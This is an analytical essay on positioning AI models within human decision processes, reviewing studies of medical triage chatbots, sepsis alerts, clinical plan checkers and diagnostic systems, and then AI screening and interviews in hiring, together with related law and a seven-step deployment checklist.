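Nurses in many American emergency departments sort patients with the Emergency Severity Index, which has five levels. Most patients end up in the middle level, which does little to show who should be seen first. *Machine-Learning-Based Electronic Triage* (Levin, Toerper and colleagues, 2018) tested a model on 172,726 past visits, more than 65% of which nurses had put in the middle level. Using only what was known at triage, the model would have moved 14,326 of the middle-level patients to a more urgent level. Of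 that group, 6.2% needed critical care or an emergency procedure, compared with 1.7% of the middle level as a whole.

A department that followed every such suggestion would therefore move up about 16 patients for each one who needed critical care or an emergency procedure. The test was retrospective and no nurse saw the suggestions, so it can't show how often nurses would have accepted the right ones.

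In this position, the model's recommendation affects the order of a queue. The nurse can overrule it, and a doctor eventually sees every patient who stays.

### Chatbots that people consult before any clinician

No nurse reviews the advice a chatbot gives someone at home, so the chatbot acts as a filter for people who follow that advice. If it tells someone with an emergency to see a doctor later in the week, that person may never enter the decision process, and no hospital will have a record of the error.

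OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for medical questions, in January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested it on 60 written cases in 16 variants each. It chose one of four levels of urgency each time: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three physicians had set the correct answers. Among cases with a single correct level, ChatGPT Health under-triaged in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%) and over-triaged in 83 of 128 responses to non-urgent cases (65%), though it sent none of the non-urgent cases to an emergency department.

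The 52% comes from only two illnesses, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). The team tested four textbook emergencies separately.

| Emergency | Responses under-triaged |
|---|---|
| Asthma attack, symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
| Asthma attack, with test results | 13 of 16 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 |
| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 5 of 16 |
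| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection | 0 of 128 |

Over all 192 responses, the rate would be 17%. Neither figure estimates how often the chatbot would under-triage real emergencies, because that depends on how many of them resemble the asthma case. The pattern in the table is more informative, because it shows that the chatbot recognised emergencies with a classic presentation but missed those in which the danger lay in how the illness would develop.

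Adding test results and vital signs raised the chatbot's accuracy on non-urgent cases from 34% to 95%, since a normal result is good evidence that nothing is badly wrong, but it showed no clear benefit for emergencies. Under-triage of emergencies went from 47% to 56%, a difference that chance could explain. In some ketoacidosis responses, the chatbot described individual results as reassuring although the diagnosis called for emergency care.

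The cases also tested anchoring. When the patient mentioned that friends or family had played down the symptoms, the recommendation changed more often in borderline cases (13% of responses, compared with 3%), though nearly all the changed answers were still clinically acceptable.

How the researchers asked for an answer may have affected the error rate as much as the chatbot's medical ability did. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) ran the same cases through six other leading models. On the same two emergencies, the under-triage rate was 17% with the original exam-style prompt. It was 50% when the team rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer freely, and 21% when the models had to answer the rewritten cases with a single letter.

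Every free-text answer counted as under-triage told the patient to get care the same day. The four-level scale has no such option, so the graders put these answers in the 24-to-48-hour category. Many free-text answers also depended on something the patient was asked to check or report, but the test allowed only one message, so there was no follow-up. The format could also have the opposite effect. In an asthma case the team wrote itself, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers but chose the matching letter in only 4 of 25 multiple-choice answers.

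So the 52% is not a general failure rate, but these errors are still dangerous, because same-day care can be too late for someone whose breathing is failing. Newer models also make them. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three chatbots on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4 of its 50 high-risk responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 of 50, and Grok 4.1 in 11 of 50.

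Sending uncertain cases to a nurse, as some of the screening designs send uncertain mammograms to radiologists, could catch these errors only with a useful measure of uncertainty. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots rated their own confidence on 112 written psychiatric cases. They rated it high 95.6% of the time, including for all 23 emergencies that they under-triaged, so a rule that referred low-confidence answers to a person would have caught none of those 23.

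An early error can be less serious if a person handles the next stage. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* compared ChatGPT and Gemini with the online symptom checker of NHS 111, the British health service's urgent-care line. Both chatbots recognised all five emergencies in the test. The NHS checker missed one, a sudden rise of pressure in the eye, but it advised a call with an NHS nurse, who could still have sent the patient to hospital. Five cases are far too few to rank the systems.

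Without a chatbot, people often rely on their own judgement rather than a clinician's. Suppose 100 people with an emergency consult a chatbot that under-triages 16% of them, and all follow its advice, so 84 go to hospital. The chatbot has helped if only 70 would have gone without it, but has done harm if 90 would have gone. A test on written cases does not measure how many would have gone without the chatbot.

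It also leaves out what happens when ordinary people ask the questions. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 1,298 people in Britain to work through medical scenarios with one of three language models or with whatever they would normally use. Given the full scenario directly, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, and they chose the right level of care no more often than the control group. Some left out important symptoms, and others did not take up correct suggestions. The models were older than those in the 2026 tests, but a better model can't fully solve the problem if users don't give it the information it needs. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji considers real-world triage the decisive test for such tools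 and thinks clinicians still do it better.

The tools have improved. *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy* used 37 real emergency patients in 2023 and found that ChatGPT's advice was unsafe in 41% of cases with version 3.5 and 22% with version 4.0. Ada, a dedicated symptom checker, gave unsafe advice in 14%.

### Alerts during care

Hospital software can continuously monitor a patient's record and warn staff when the patient seems to be deteriorating. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is the most common target because early antibiotics save lives. An alert can prompt treatment that staff have not started, and patients without an alert still receive ordinary care.

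*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the sepsis model of Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. Hundreds of hospitals had already adopted the model. Its AUC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. At the threshold tested, it had a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%, and it raised an alert in 18% of all stays.

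Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays, so only 12% of the alerts were for patients who had it. Staff had already recognised many of these patients, so the alerts could add even less than that figure suggests. Only 183 patients with sepsis had an alert and had not received antibiotics in time, about one in 38 of the patients with an alert. Staff who check 37 other patients for each useful warning will probably start to dismiss alerts quickly, a tendency known as alert fatigue. Besides taking a minute to read, an unhelpful alert therefore lowers the chance that staff will act on the next useful one.

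A later study from the same university shows why accuracy figures for such alerts can mislead. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, found that the Epic model's AUC was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When they also excluded predictions made after clinicians had begun to suspect sepsis, the AUC fell to about 0.5, no better than chance. Doctors who suspect an infection order blood tests, and the model uses the record of those orders. Much of its apparent accuracy therefore came from the suspicions of the doctors it was supposed to warn. This is an extreme form of dependence between two stages, because the alert tends to come when the doctor already suspects sepsis.

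Epic released a new version in 2022 that hospitals can train on their own patients' data. The stronger evidence for sepsis alerts comes from TREWS, a different system developed at Johns Hopkins University. *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis* (Adams, Henry and colleagues, 2022) reports on its use in five hospitals. Among 6,877 patients with sepsis who had an alert before receiving antibiotics, those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had a death rate 3.3 percentage points lower than the others, after adjustment for how ill the patients were.

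The hospitals did not randomise the alerts. Clinicians may confirm an alert sooner when the diagnosis is plain or the ward is quiet, and either could improve survival even if the model had no effect. The result still suggests that how staff respond to an alert matters as much as the prediction, so a hospital should record how quickly staff act on alerts and how often they dismiss correct ones.

### Checking the clinician's plan

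A model can also look for mistakes in what a clinician has already written. Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, does this with a tool called AI Consult. As the clinician completes each part of the visit record, a language model (GPT-4o in the study) reviews it in the background. The tool shows green if the model finds no problem and yellow for a moderate concern, which the clinician may open or ignore. Red marks a possible danger to the patient. The clinician then has to read the explanation before going on, but still makes the decision.

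*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, handled by clinicians with or without a language model tool. Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. This is some of the best evidence for a language model at any stage of care, because it comes from clinicians treating real patients in their normal work.

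AI Consult's timing probably helps, because it comments on the patient in the room while the plan can still change, whereas a sepsis alert can interrupt a doctor who is busy with someone else. AI Consult also uses colour levels to limit interruptions to the worst problems, which should reduce alert fatigue.

The study provides limited evidence that the tool benefits patients. The reviewers judged written records, and a clinician prompted by the tool may write a fuller note without treating the patient differently. Patients in the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they reported feeling better, though most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, took part in the research.

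Position also limits what a checker of this kind can find. It works from the clinician's account of the patient, which leaves out any symptom that nobody asked about. The checker can flag the missing question but can't supply the answer. The experiments on clinicians' input described earlier showed that a flawed account can also lead a model to make the same mistake.

### Whether early placement gives a model its hardest task

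One reason to place models late would be if they perform much worse at the start of a case than at the end. The evidence most often cited for this difference is from a 2026 study by Rao, Esmail and colleagues. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* tested 21 language models on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The questions followed the order of a consultation, starting with the differential diagnosis (the list of diseases that could explain the symptoms), then the tests to order, the final diagnosis and the treatment.

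The models were weakest at the first step and strongest at the final diagnosis. In many instances, they failed to give a fully correct answer to more than 80% of differential-diagnosis questions. According to Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that led the study, all the models reached a correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had all the relevant information.

Much of this contrast may come from the scoring. To count as fully correct, an answer had to include every correct option and no incorrect one, which is much harder for a long list than for a single diagnosis. A model that classifies each of eight options correctly 82% of the time, independently of the others, would fail about 80% of such questions (1 − 0.82^8). The gap is smaller in the paper's regression of accuracy on question type, where differential diagnosis is about 21 percentage points below final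 diagnosis.

The difference is still substantial, but we can infer little from the test about the models' best performance, because Rao and colleagues switched off optional reasoning settings and web search. They also didn't have clinicians answer the same questions, so the study can't show whether early diagnosis is harder for models than for people.

*Comparative analysis of large language models in clinical diagnosis* offers a cleaner comparison because the task stayed the same while the information grew. The models had to name the main diagnosis in 104 difficult cases. Early diagnosis was harder, with the best model right in 42% of cases from the first presentation and 56% once basic laboratory and imaging results were available.

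Doctors also have less information at triage. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a study in Science in which researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston hospital, tested an OpenAI reasoning model, partly on real emergency cases. The model and two experienced physicians each diagnosed 76 patients from their records as they stood at different points in their care. With only the triage information, the model named the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 67% of cases, compared with 55% and 50% for the physicians. epocrates' summary of the study, *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), suggests that second opinions may be especially useful early in care, when information is limited.

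Early placement therefore gives a model a harder task, but not necessarily a smaller advantage over the person it helps. If the model is an adviser, that advantage is the relevant measure. A triage nurse could gain from a model that is wrong a third of the time if the alternative is wrong half the time. If the model is a filter, its absolute error rate matters more, because nobody corrects its mistakes.

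Judging urgency is also a separate task from naming the disease. A nurse who can't tell whether crushing chest pain comes from a heart attack or a blood clot in the lung can still send the patient for immediate care. ChatGPT Health identified ketoacidosis but wrongly recommended waiting.

### The Microsoft study and the last word

The strongest case for giving a model more authority comes from MAI-DxO, a system that Microsoft AI presented in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) alongside a paper in Science. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version. The test uses 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. A doctor or a model starts with two or three sentences about the patient and must ask questions and order tests to learn more. Another language model holds the full case file and reveals only what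 is asked for. MAI-DxO has one language model play five doctors, including one who looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and one who objects to wasteful tests.

One case shows how this can correct a bad start. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, settled on a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. With the same model simulating the panel, MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitiser at the outset and confirmed the correct diagnosis for $795. Across all the cases, the panel cut the average cost by 40% but raised o3's accuracy only from 78.6% to 81.9%, so most of the diagnostic ability was already in the underlying model.

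EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports results published in *Science*. Microsoft's MAI-DxO system correctly diagnosed 83% of a set of difficult cases, while physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO was right in 80% and physicians in 47%.

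With a gap this large, accuracy depends heavily on who makes the final decision. If the errors are independent, only the model is right in 53% of the difficult cases, and only the physician is right in 6%. By the earlier formula for advice, a physician who accepts 60% of the correct advice they disagree with, and 20% of the wrong advice, would be right in 67% of the difficult cases. That is almost double the physician's unaided score but 16 points below the model's. On these figures, letting physicians veto any diagnosis would lead to many fewer correct ones.

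These figures may not carry over to ordinary care. The physicians were generalists working alone on cases that would normally go to specialists or a team. More importantly, as Nori and colleagues acknowledge, none of the journal patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so the test could not measure false positives. The 83% could accompany either high or low specificity. If specificity is low, false alarms would far outnumber correct diagnoses in a clinic where serious disease is as rare as cancer is in screening.

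Simulated cases also leave out some of the hardest work, because someone has already noticed which facts matter, examined the patient competently and written the findings in clinical language. Every question gets a clear answer, and the software generates a plausible result for any test missing from the original case, whereas real patients forget, misunderstand or leave. Real tests can also take hours while the patient gets worse, and much of emergency medicine is choosing what to do during those hours.

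The results support giving a model more freedom to reopen a decision than to close one. In triage, the model's advice could raise a patient's priority without anyone's agreement, but a clinician would have to agree before it was lowered. Like any OR rule, this reduces misses but causes more false alarms, which a crowded department may not have the staff to handle. It also gives up any advantage the model may have in recognising patients who can safely wait.

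According to EconoTimes, Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess in which real patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. Patients who turn out to have nothing serious would supply the missing data on specificity, if the hospital follows them long enough to confirm the absence of serious illness.

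## Evidence from hiring

A breast-screening service can recall every woman who seems to need further tests, and a biopsy then establishes whether she has cancer. Employers have a limited number of jobs to fill and no equivalent of a biopsy. In *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025) analysed 799,108 applications to eight American technology companies. The average vacancy attracted 233 applicants, of whom about 36 passed the first screening, 7 got past the first interview and 2 received offers.

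Suppose 40 of the 233 applicants could do the job well. With two jobs to fill, even a perfect process would turn away 38 of them, so its sensitivity could not exceed 5%. The employer cares more about the positive predictive value, the share of people hired who turn out to be suitable. Applicants care about being considered properly, but an employer can fill both jobs with good workers while ignoring most of the suitable applicants.

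People also disagree about who is suitable. Two managers may want different things from someone in the same job, and a person who does well in one team may do badly in another. Researchers therefore use substitute measures of suitability, such as passing a final interview or staying in the job for a month. Most of these are available only for applicants who passed the earlier stages, and Li, Raymond and Bergman tried to narrow this gap with their exploratory model.

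### An AI interview before the shortlist

Earlier experiments mostly tested software that scored material employers already collected. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) summarises the best-known results. Hoffman and colleagues (2017) found that when managers overrode job-test scores, the people they hired left sooner than those they would have hired by following the scores. Bo Cowgill (2020) found that a machine-learning model chose better candidates from their CVs than human reviewers did, and selected more people with unconventional backgrounds for interview. But a CV screener can improve selection only by making better use of what applicants have written about themselves.

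Aka and colleagues tested software that interviews applicants for 30 to 40 minutes. It asks about each skill the job requires, follows up on the answers and rates the applicant's level from "not familiar" to "senior". Recruiters then receive a report. The team ran two experiments on micro1, the recruitment platform that developed the software. Two of the four authors list micro1 among their affiliations.

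The first experiment held the pool of applicants fixed. Of 4,323 people who applied for four technical jobs, 1,108 completed the AI interview. The team randomly assigned each of these to either recruiters who saw a CV and a keyword score or recruiters who also saw the AI report. A hiring manager then interviewed everyone on the shortlists without knowing which recruiters had chosen them. The second experiment made the AI interview part of the application for a junior engineering job and randomised people as they applied.

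| | Report shown or hidden, same pool | AI interview required or not |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants randomised | 1,108 | 34,493 |
| Finalists | 140 | 70 |
| Finalists who passed, without AI report | 29% | 34% |
| Finalists who passed, with AI report | 46% | 54% |
| Difference (standard error), in percentage points | 17.5 (8.5) | 20.0 (11.8) |
| Probability of so large a difference by chance | 3.4% | 14.9% |

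These figures count finalists who missed the last interview as failures.

In the first experiment, the recruiters with the report chose people with lower keyword scores but better demonstrated skills. The report gave them information that the CV could not. Among people who completed the AI interview in the second experiment, 21% had listed a required skill that the software rated "not familiar". An independent developer who checked 60 transcripts agreed with 96% of the ratings and was stricter than the software in every disagreement. In the platform's past data, the report improved predictions of who would pass the final interview much more for junior candidates (AUC 0.62 to 0.79) than for others (0.78 to 0.86). This is probably because junior candidates have less on their CVs.

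The 46% and 29% are positive predictive values, so they measure how good the finalists were, not how many good applicants the recruiters rejected. Each side had about 550 applicants and 70 places on the shortlist. If 110 applicants on each side would have passed the final interview, recruiters with the report found about 32 of them and missed 78, while recruiters without it found about 20 and missed 90. The team could have estimated the real numbers by sending the hiring manager a random sample of the rejected applicants.

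Passing an interview also doesn't mean that someone will do the job well. If the AI asks much the same questions as the manager, it will pick out people who do well in that kind of interview, whether or not they make better engineers. Aka and colleagues have no data on job performance or retention. *AI Integration in Hiring*, a trial that Ali et al. (2026) registered in August, may help because it will test whether having AI assess CVs before recruiters do changes the quality of the employees hired.

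### When an optional interview becomes a filter

The result of the second experiment is less certain. Recruiters in each group chose 35 finalists. In the group with AI interviews 19 passed, compared with 12 in the group without, a difference of seven people, or 20 percentage points. Adjusting for the candidates' characteristics widened the gap to 26 points (p = 0.031). But the recruiters with AI reports also had 25,536 applicants to choose from, compared with 8,957 for the others, which could have given them better finalists even without better information. In the team's simulations, the larger pool accounts for between 0 and 4.5 of the 20 points. The team also planned to split applicants 70/30 between the groups but ended up with 74/26. That discrepancy is too large to be chance, though the groups were alike on nearly every recorded characteristic.

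About 75% of the people invited to the AI interview never completed it. Recruiters were free to shortlist these 19,133 applicants but in practice ignored them, so the interview, which was meant to supply information, worked as a filter. Only 287 of the roughly 6,400 people who completed the interview met the platform's pass mark. If the same share of the 19,133 would have met it, recruiters passed over about 860 applicants who were good enough to pass.

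That assumption is uncertain but plausible, because an applicant's predicted chance of passing was almost unrelated to dropping out once the team accounted for other characteristics. Those who completed the interview seem to have been keener to move. Five months later, 22% of them reported a new job on LinkedIn, compared with 16% of those who had not completed it. An employer may value keenness, but requiring the interview also deters people who already have a good job and little spare time.

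The AI interview also shifts much of the work of screening to applicants. Aka and colleagues estimate that it cut recruiters' work from 160 hours to 82, and that applicants spent about 4,170 hours talking to the software, or 53 hours for each hour the recruiters saved.

Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, measured this kind of deterrence more directly. They advertised three kinds of technology job in the United States and randomly assigned 3,296 applicants to different next steps. Some only had to click a link to confirm their interest, some had to attend a live online interview, and most had to record answers to set questions without an interviewer.

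| Share who completed the next step | Click a link | Live interview | Recorded interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 85% | 68% | 40% |
| Postgraduate degree | 88% | 77% | 41% |
| Top 10% by experience | 89% | 78% | 36% |
| Top 10% by CV score | 92% | 71% | 44% |

Since 15% of applicants didn't click a link, some of the 75% in the study by Aka and colleagues would probably have dropped out anyway. Avery's team found that recorded interviews reduced completion by 38 to 53 percentage points among the best applicants, across eight measures of qualification, compared with 45 points overall. Good applicants left at about the same rate as everyone else, so the table doesn't support Aka and colleagues' description of the deterrence as concentrated among the most qualified. Losing applicants at the same rate regardless of quality is still a problem for a screening stage, because it shrinks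 the pool without improving it. Women were also 5 points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview.

Telling applicants that AI rather than a person would judge the recording lowered completion by only 3 points, which could be chance. In a separate survey experiment, people considered recorded interviews less fair than live ones. They also expected employers to invite more applicants to recorded interviews, and so expected more competition. An employer that has invited few applicants might therefore lose fewer of them by telling them how many it invited.

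### Who judges the interview better

Avery and colleagues also had a commercial AI tool and professional recruiters score the same 1,019 completed interviews. A year later, they looked up the candidates on LinkedIn and found about 80% of them. This avoids much of the selective-labels problem, because a person's later career is visible whether or not this employer wanted them. Screening studies use cancer registries in much the same way, although a new job is a far less reliable sign of ability than a diagnosis is of cancer.

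Candidates whose AI score was one standard deviation higher were 7 percentage points more likely to have found a new job or role. For the recruiters' scores, the difference was 4 points, and these scores added almost no predictive power to the AI score. Both were weak predictors, as even the AI score explained only 2% of the variation between candidates. The two also produced different shortlists, with women making up 58% of the AI tool's top tenth and 37% of the recruiters'.

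Anchoring may be one reason the recruiters' predictions were weaker. Their scores for later answers had correlations above 0.8 with their score for the first, compared with about 0.5 for the AI tool. Adding the recruiters' later scores to their first therefore hardly improved predictions, while each extra AI score helped a little.

### AI interviewers and human decisions

Replacing a required interview with an AI interview need not drive most applicants away. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested this with a recruitment company that fills entry-level customer-service jobs in the Philippines. After an initial screening, applicants spoke to a human recruiter or an AI voice agent, or could choose between them. Human recruiters then reviewed the interview and a standardised test and made every decision, so the AI was used only to gather information.

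According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment systems, the main comparison covers 53,660 applicants. Of those assigned to an AI interviewer, 9.73% received an offer, compared with 8.70% of those assigned to a person, or about ten more offers per 1,000 applicants. Only 5% ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, though another 7% of interviews had technical problems. When applicants could choose, 78% chose the AI.

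The evidence suggests that the extra offers did not come from recruiters becoming more lenient, which was possible because the company made an offer to anyone who met its standard. Among people who accepted an offer, those whom the AI had interviewed were 6% more likely to start work and 6% more likely to be working there a month later. A later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026), reports that the productivity of the people hired did not fall.

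AI interviews covered more of the required topics, which may explain the gain. But recruiters reviewed their own interviews in the human group and the AI's in the AI group, so a company might get part of the benefit by having one recruiter interview and another decide. The savings are also uncertain because, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI's interviews. After the study ended, Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment company.

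### When the screening model resembles the manager

In cancer screening, a filter does less harm when the cases it misses are ones the next reader would also miss. In hiring, an employer with few places to fill has the opposite interest, because it can accept losing some suitable applicants but wants the second judgement to catch the unsuitable ones the first let through.

Suppose 40 of 200 job applicants are suitable. A model passes 80% of the suitable applicants and 30% of the unsuitable ones, which leaves 32 suitable people and 48 unsuitable ones. A manager then reviews those 80 with the same pass rates. If the manager and the model err independently, the manager approves about 26 suitable people and 14 unsuitable ones, so 64% of those approved are suitable. If they make identical errors, the manager approves all 80, and the suitable share stays at 40%.

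Parasurama and Ipeirotis prove a more general version of this for normally distributed scores. For a given level of model and manager accuracy, the people hired are better on average when the two scores are less correlated, within a range that depends on those accuracies. Yet companies often train screening models on the past decisions of their recruiters or managers, which tends to make the scores more correlated.

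Balancing a shortlist also achieves less when the hiring manager's scores resemble the model's. Suppose 70 men and 30 women apply, and the model shortlists the ten highest-scoring people from each group. If the manager's scores are unrelated to the model's, all 20 finalists have the same chance of being hired, and on average half of those hired will be women. If her scores are identical to the model's, she will choose the top-ranked applicants, who would have reached the shortlist without balancing.

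Parasurama and Ipeirotis estimate that real companies fall in between, with an average correlation of 0.43 between the two scores. They also simulate balanced shortlists for jobs with more male than female applicants. In the simulation, women make up 31% of applicants, 50% of the shortlist and 41% of those the manager selects. In engineering, where the scores were more alike than average, the figures are 23%, 50% and 36%. So a drop in the share of women after the shortlist doesn't by itself show that a manager is biased.

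The team did not observe either score and predicted both from the text of CVs. CVs leave out what a manager learns by meeting a candidate, so the true correlation may be lower and balanced shortlists may work better than the simulation suggests. The simulation also assumes that managers judge finalists the same way when they know the shortlist is balanced. The data do not measure how well people performed after being hired, so the prediction about quality remains theoretical.

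### Recommendations that break a tie

Many employers rely on a human decision to correct a model's bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether people correct it when they choose applicants to interview. They recruited 575 people online in the United States, 528 of whom provided usable data. In each task, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three. Four of the candidates were equally qualified, two White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was plainly unsuitable. Picking three qualified candidates therefore meant choosing more people from one group than from the other.

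Participants showed no significant preference for either group when they had no advice or when the recommendations were balanced. When a simulated AI recommended only White candidates for well-paid jobs, participants chose mostly White candidates 90% of the time. When it recommended only the other group, they favored that group 91% of the time. For low-paid jobs, they followed equally extreme advice about 85% of the time. Participants matched milder bias almost exactly. For well-paid jobs, an AI that favored White candidates in 74% of tasks led participants to do so in 75%.

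The advice was easy to follow because the four candidates for the three places were equally good, so no choice was wrong. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would pass over a clearly better candidate because a model told them to. The mild bias came from tests of three real language models ranking CVs, but the extreme version was invented to find the limits of the effect. Most participants had little or no hiring experience, and they had no stake in the outcome. Professional recruiters might resist more, although participants with more hiring experience did not clearly respond differently.

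Ties are common in real shortlisting, however, and this kind of bias is hard to see in a single shortlist, because a fair model that picked two of the four candidates at random would choose both White candidates one time in six. The pattern becomes visible only over many vacancies, so an employer is more likely to detect it by counting recommendations than by asking each recruiter to watch for it. Even participants who called the advice unimportant changed their choices by 49 points, on average, when it strongly favored the group that stereotypes would not predict.

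### Seven stages at a public employment agency

Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, followed a whole hiring process at Barcelona Activa, the city council's employment agency. The audit covers about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings from September 2017 to September 2022. An agency analyst uses TalentClue, a commercial platform, to search for candidates, then sends employers a shortlist.

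| Stage | What happens | What the agency lacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An employer submits a vacancy | A set procedure for checking the requirements |
| 2 | The agency assigns it to one analyst | A way to compare analysts' decisions |
| 3 | The analyst chooses keywords and filters | A record of the keywords |
| 4 | TalentClue searches the profiles | The vendor's matching and ranking rules |
| 5 | The platform returns the matches | A record of whom it left out |
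| 6 | The analyst draws up a shortlist | Reasons for including or excluding people |
| 7 | The employer interviews and hires | Systematic data on the outcome |

The audit found no significant difference between men and women when it compared only the start and end of the process. Women were 51.5% of the registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, but the shortlists were less even.

| Share of candidates shortlisted | Women | Men | Women's rate ÷ men's |
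|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.5% | 9.4% | 1.01 |
| Salary of €15,000–24,000 | 7.4% | 9.5% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.7% | 8.1% | 0.83 |
| Part-time jobs | 12.1% | 11.7% | 1.03 |
| Full-time jobs | 9.0% | 11.9% | 0.76 |

American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. By that measure, women were at a disadvantage for full-time and middle-salary jobs, although the overall figures did not show this. Some of the gap arose after the software's search. In real estate and architecture, women were 27% of the candidates whom the platform matched to vacancies but 15% of those on the shortlists. The analyst chose the shortlists, though the platform's ranking may have influenced the choice.

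The audit can't show how much of any gap is unjustified, because the data contain nothing about candidates' skills or experience. It also can't separate the effects of the platform, the analysts and the employers. It found no candidates aged 55 or over, a group that makes up 15.6% of the city's workforce, but this could reflect either exclusion or a gap in the data. The vendor did not disclose its methods, so it is unclear whether TalentClue's ranking used machine learning. The case is best read as evidence about record-keeping. Without a list of the profiles that stage 5 left out, the agency can't draw a random sample of them to estimate the false omission rate.

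From 2017 to 2022, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points to 1.3, while the overall rate fell from roughly 18% to 9%. An audit of either year alone would have been misleading about the other.

### How the law treats an early score

European data-protection law restricts decisions that software alone makes about people when the effects are legal or similarly serious. In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice made it harder for employers to avoid this rule by having a recruiter confirm each rejection. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan because of her score, and SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

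The ruling concerns credit, but its reasoning would also apply to a CV score that recruiters nearly always follow. Measurements like those described in this section could show whether recruiters do so. An employer whose recruiters never open applications below a certain score would find it hard to argue that people make those rejections. The law allows some automated decisions, for example with the applicant's explicit consent, but applicants must then be able to have a person review the result.

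In the United States, *Mobley v. Workday* is about who is responsible for an early rejection. Derek Mobley says that employers using Workday's software turned him down for more than 100 jobs, and alleges discrimination by race, age and disability. In July 2024, a federal court in California let the main claims go ahead on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. The court pointed to the software's alleged role in recommending some applicants and rejecting others, rather than just carrying out the employers' instructions. In May 2025, the court gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 and over to pursue the age claim together. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

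New York City requires annual bias audits of automated hiring tools, but the audits cover only the tool, not the process around it. Galdón-Clavell cites a study of 391 employers in which only 5% had published an audit, and 96% of the published audits reported ratios above the 0.8 benchmark. The Barcelona agency would also have passed an audit of overall selection rates.

The EU's AI Act will go further. It classes software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk, whether the software rejects people itself or only advises a recruiter. Suppliers will have to manage risks and monitor their systems in use, and the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits and the danger of relying on it too readily. The act exempts some software that only prepares or checks human work, but not software that profiles individuals, which most candidate scoring probably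 does. These high-risk duties do not yet bind employers or suppliers. According to Galdón-Clavell, amendments agreed in May 2026 postponed the deadline to December 2, 2027.

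## Choosing a position and testing it

An operator with a model and an existing decision process can choose between positions in seven steps.

| Step | What to choose | Sign that it has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the outcome | What counts as a positive case, and how long to wait for it to appear | A longer follow-up changes which position is best |
| 2. Set prices | The cost of a miss and of a false alarm, in human readings | Small changes in an uncertain price reverse the choice |
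| 3. Run the model unseen | The threshold and the length of the run | The model flags far more or fewer cases than expected |
| 4. Count errors jointly | Which human judgement to set beside the model's | There are too few positive cases to fill the table |
| 5. Simulate each position | The main arrangement, named before anyone sees results | The winner depends on a guess about how people will respond |
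| 6. Launch in stages | The share of cases, and limits for stopping | People judge less accurately than the simulation assumed |
| 7. Monitor | The signals, and who may act on them | An alarm sounds and nobody has the authority to stop the model |

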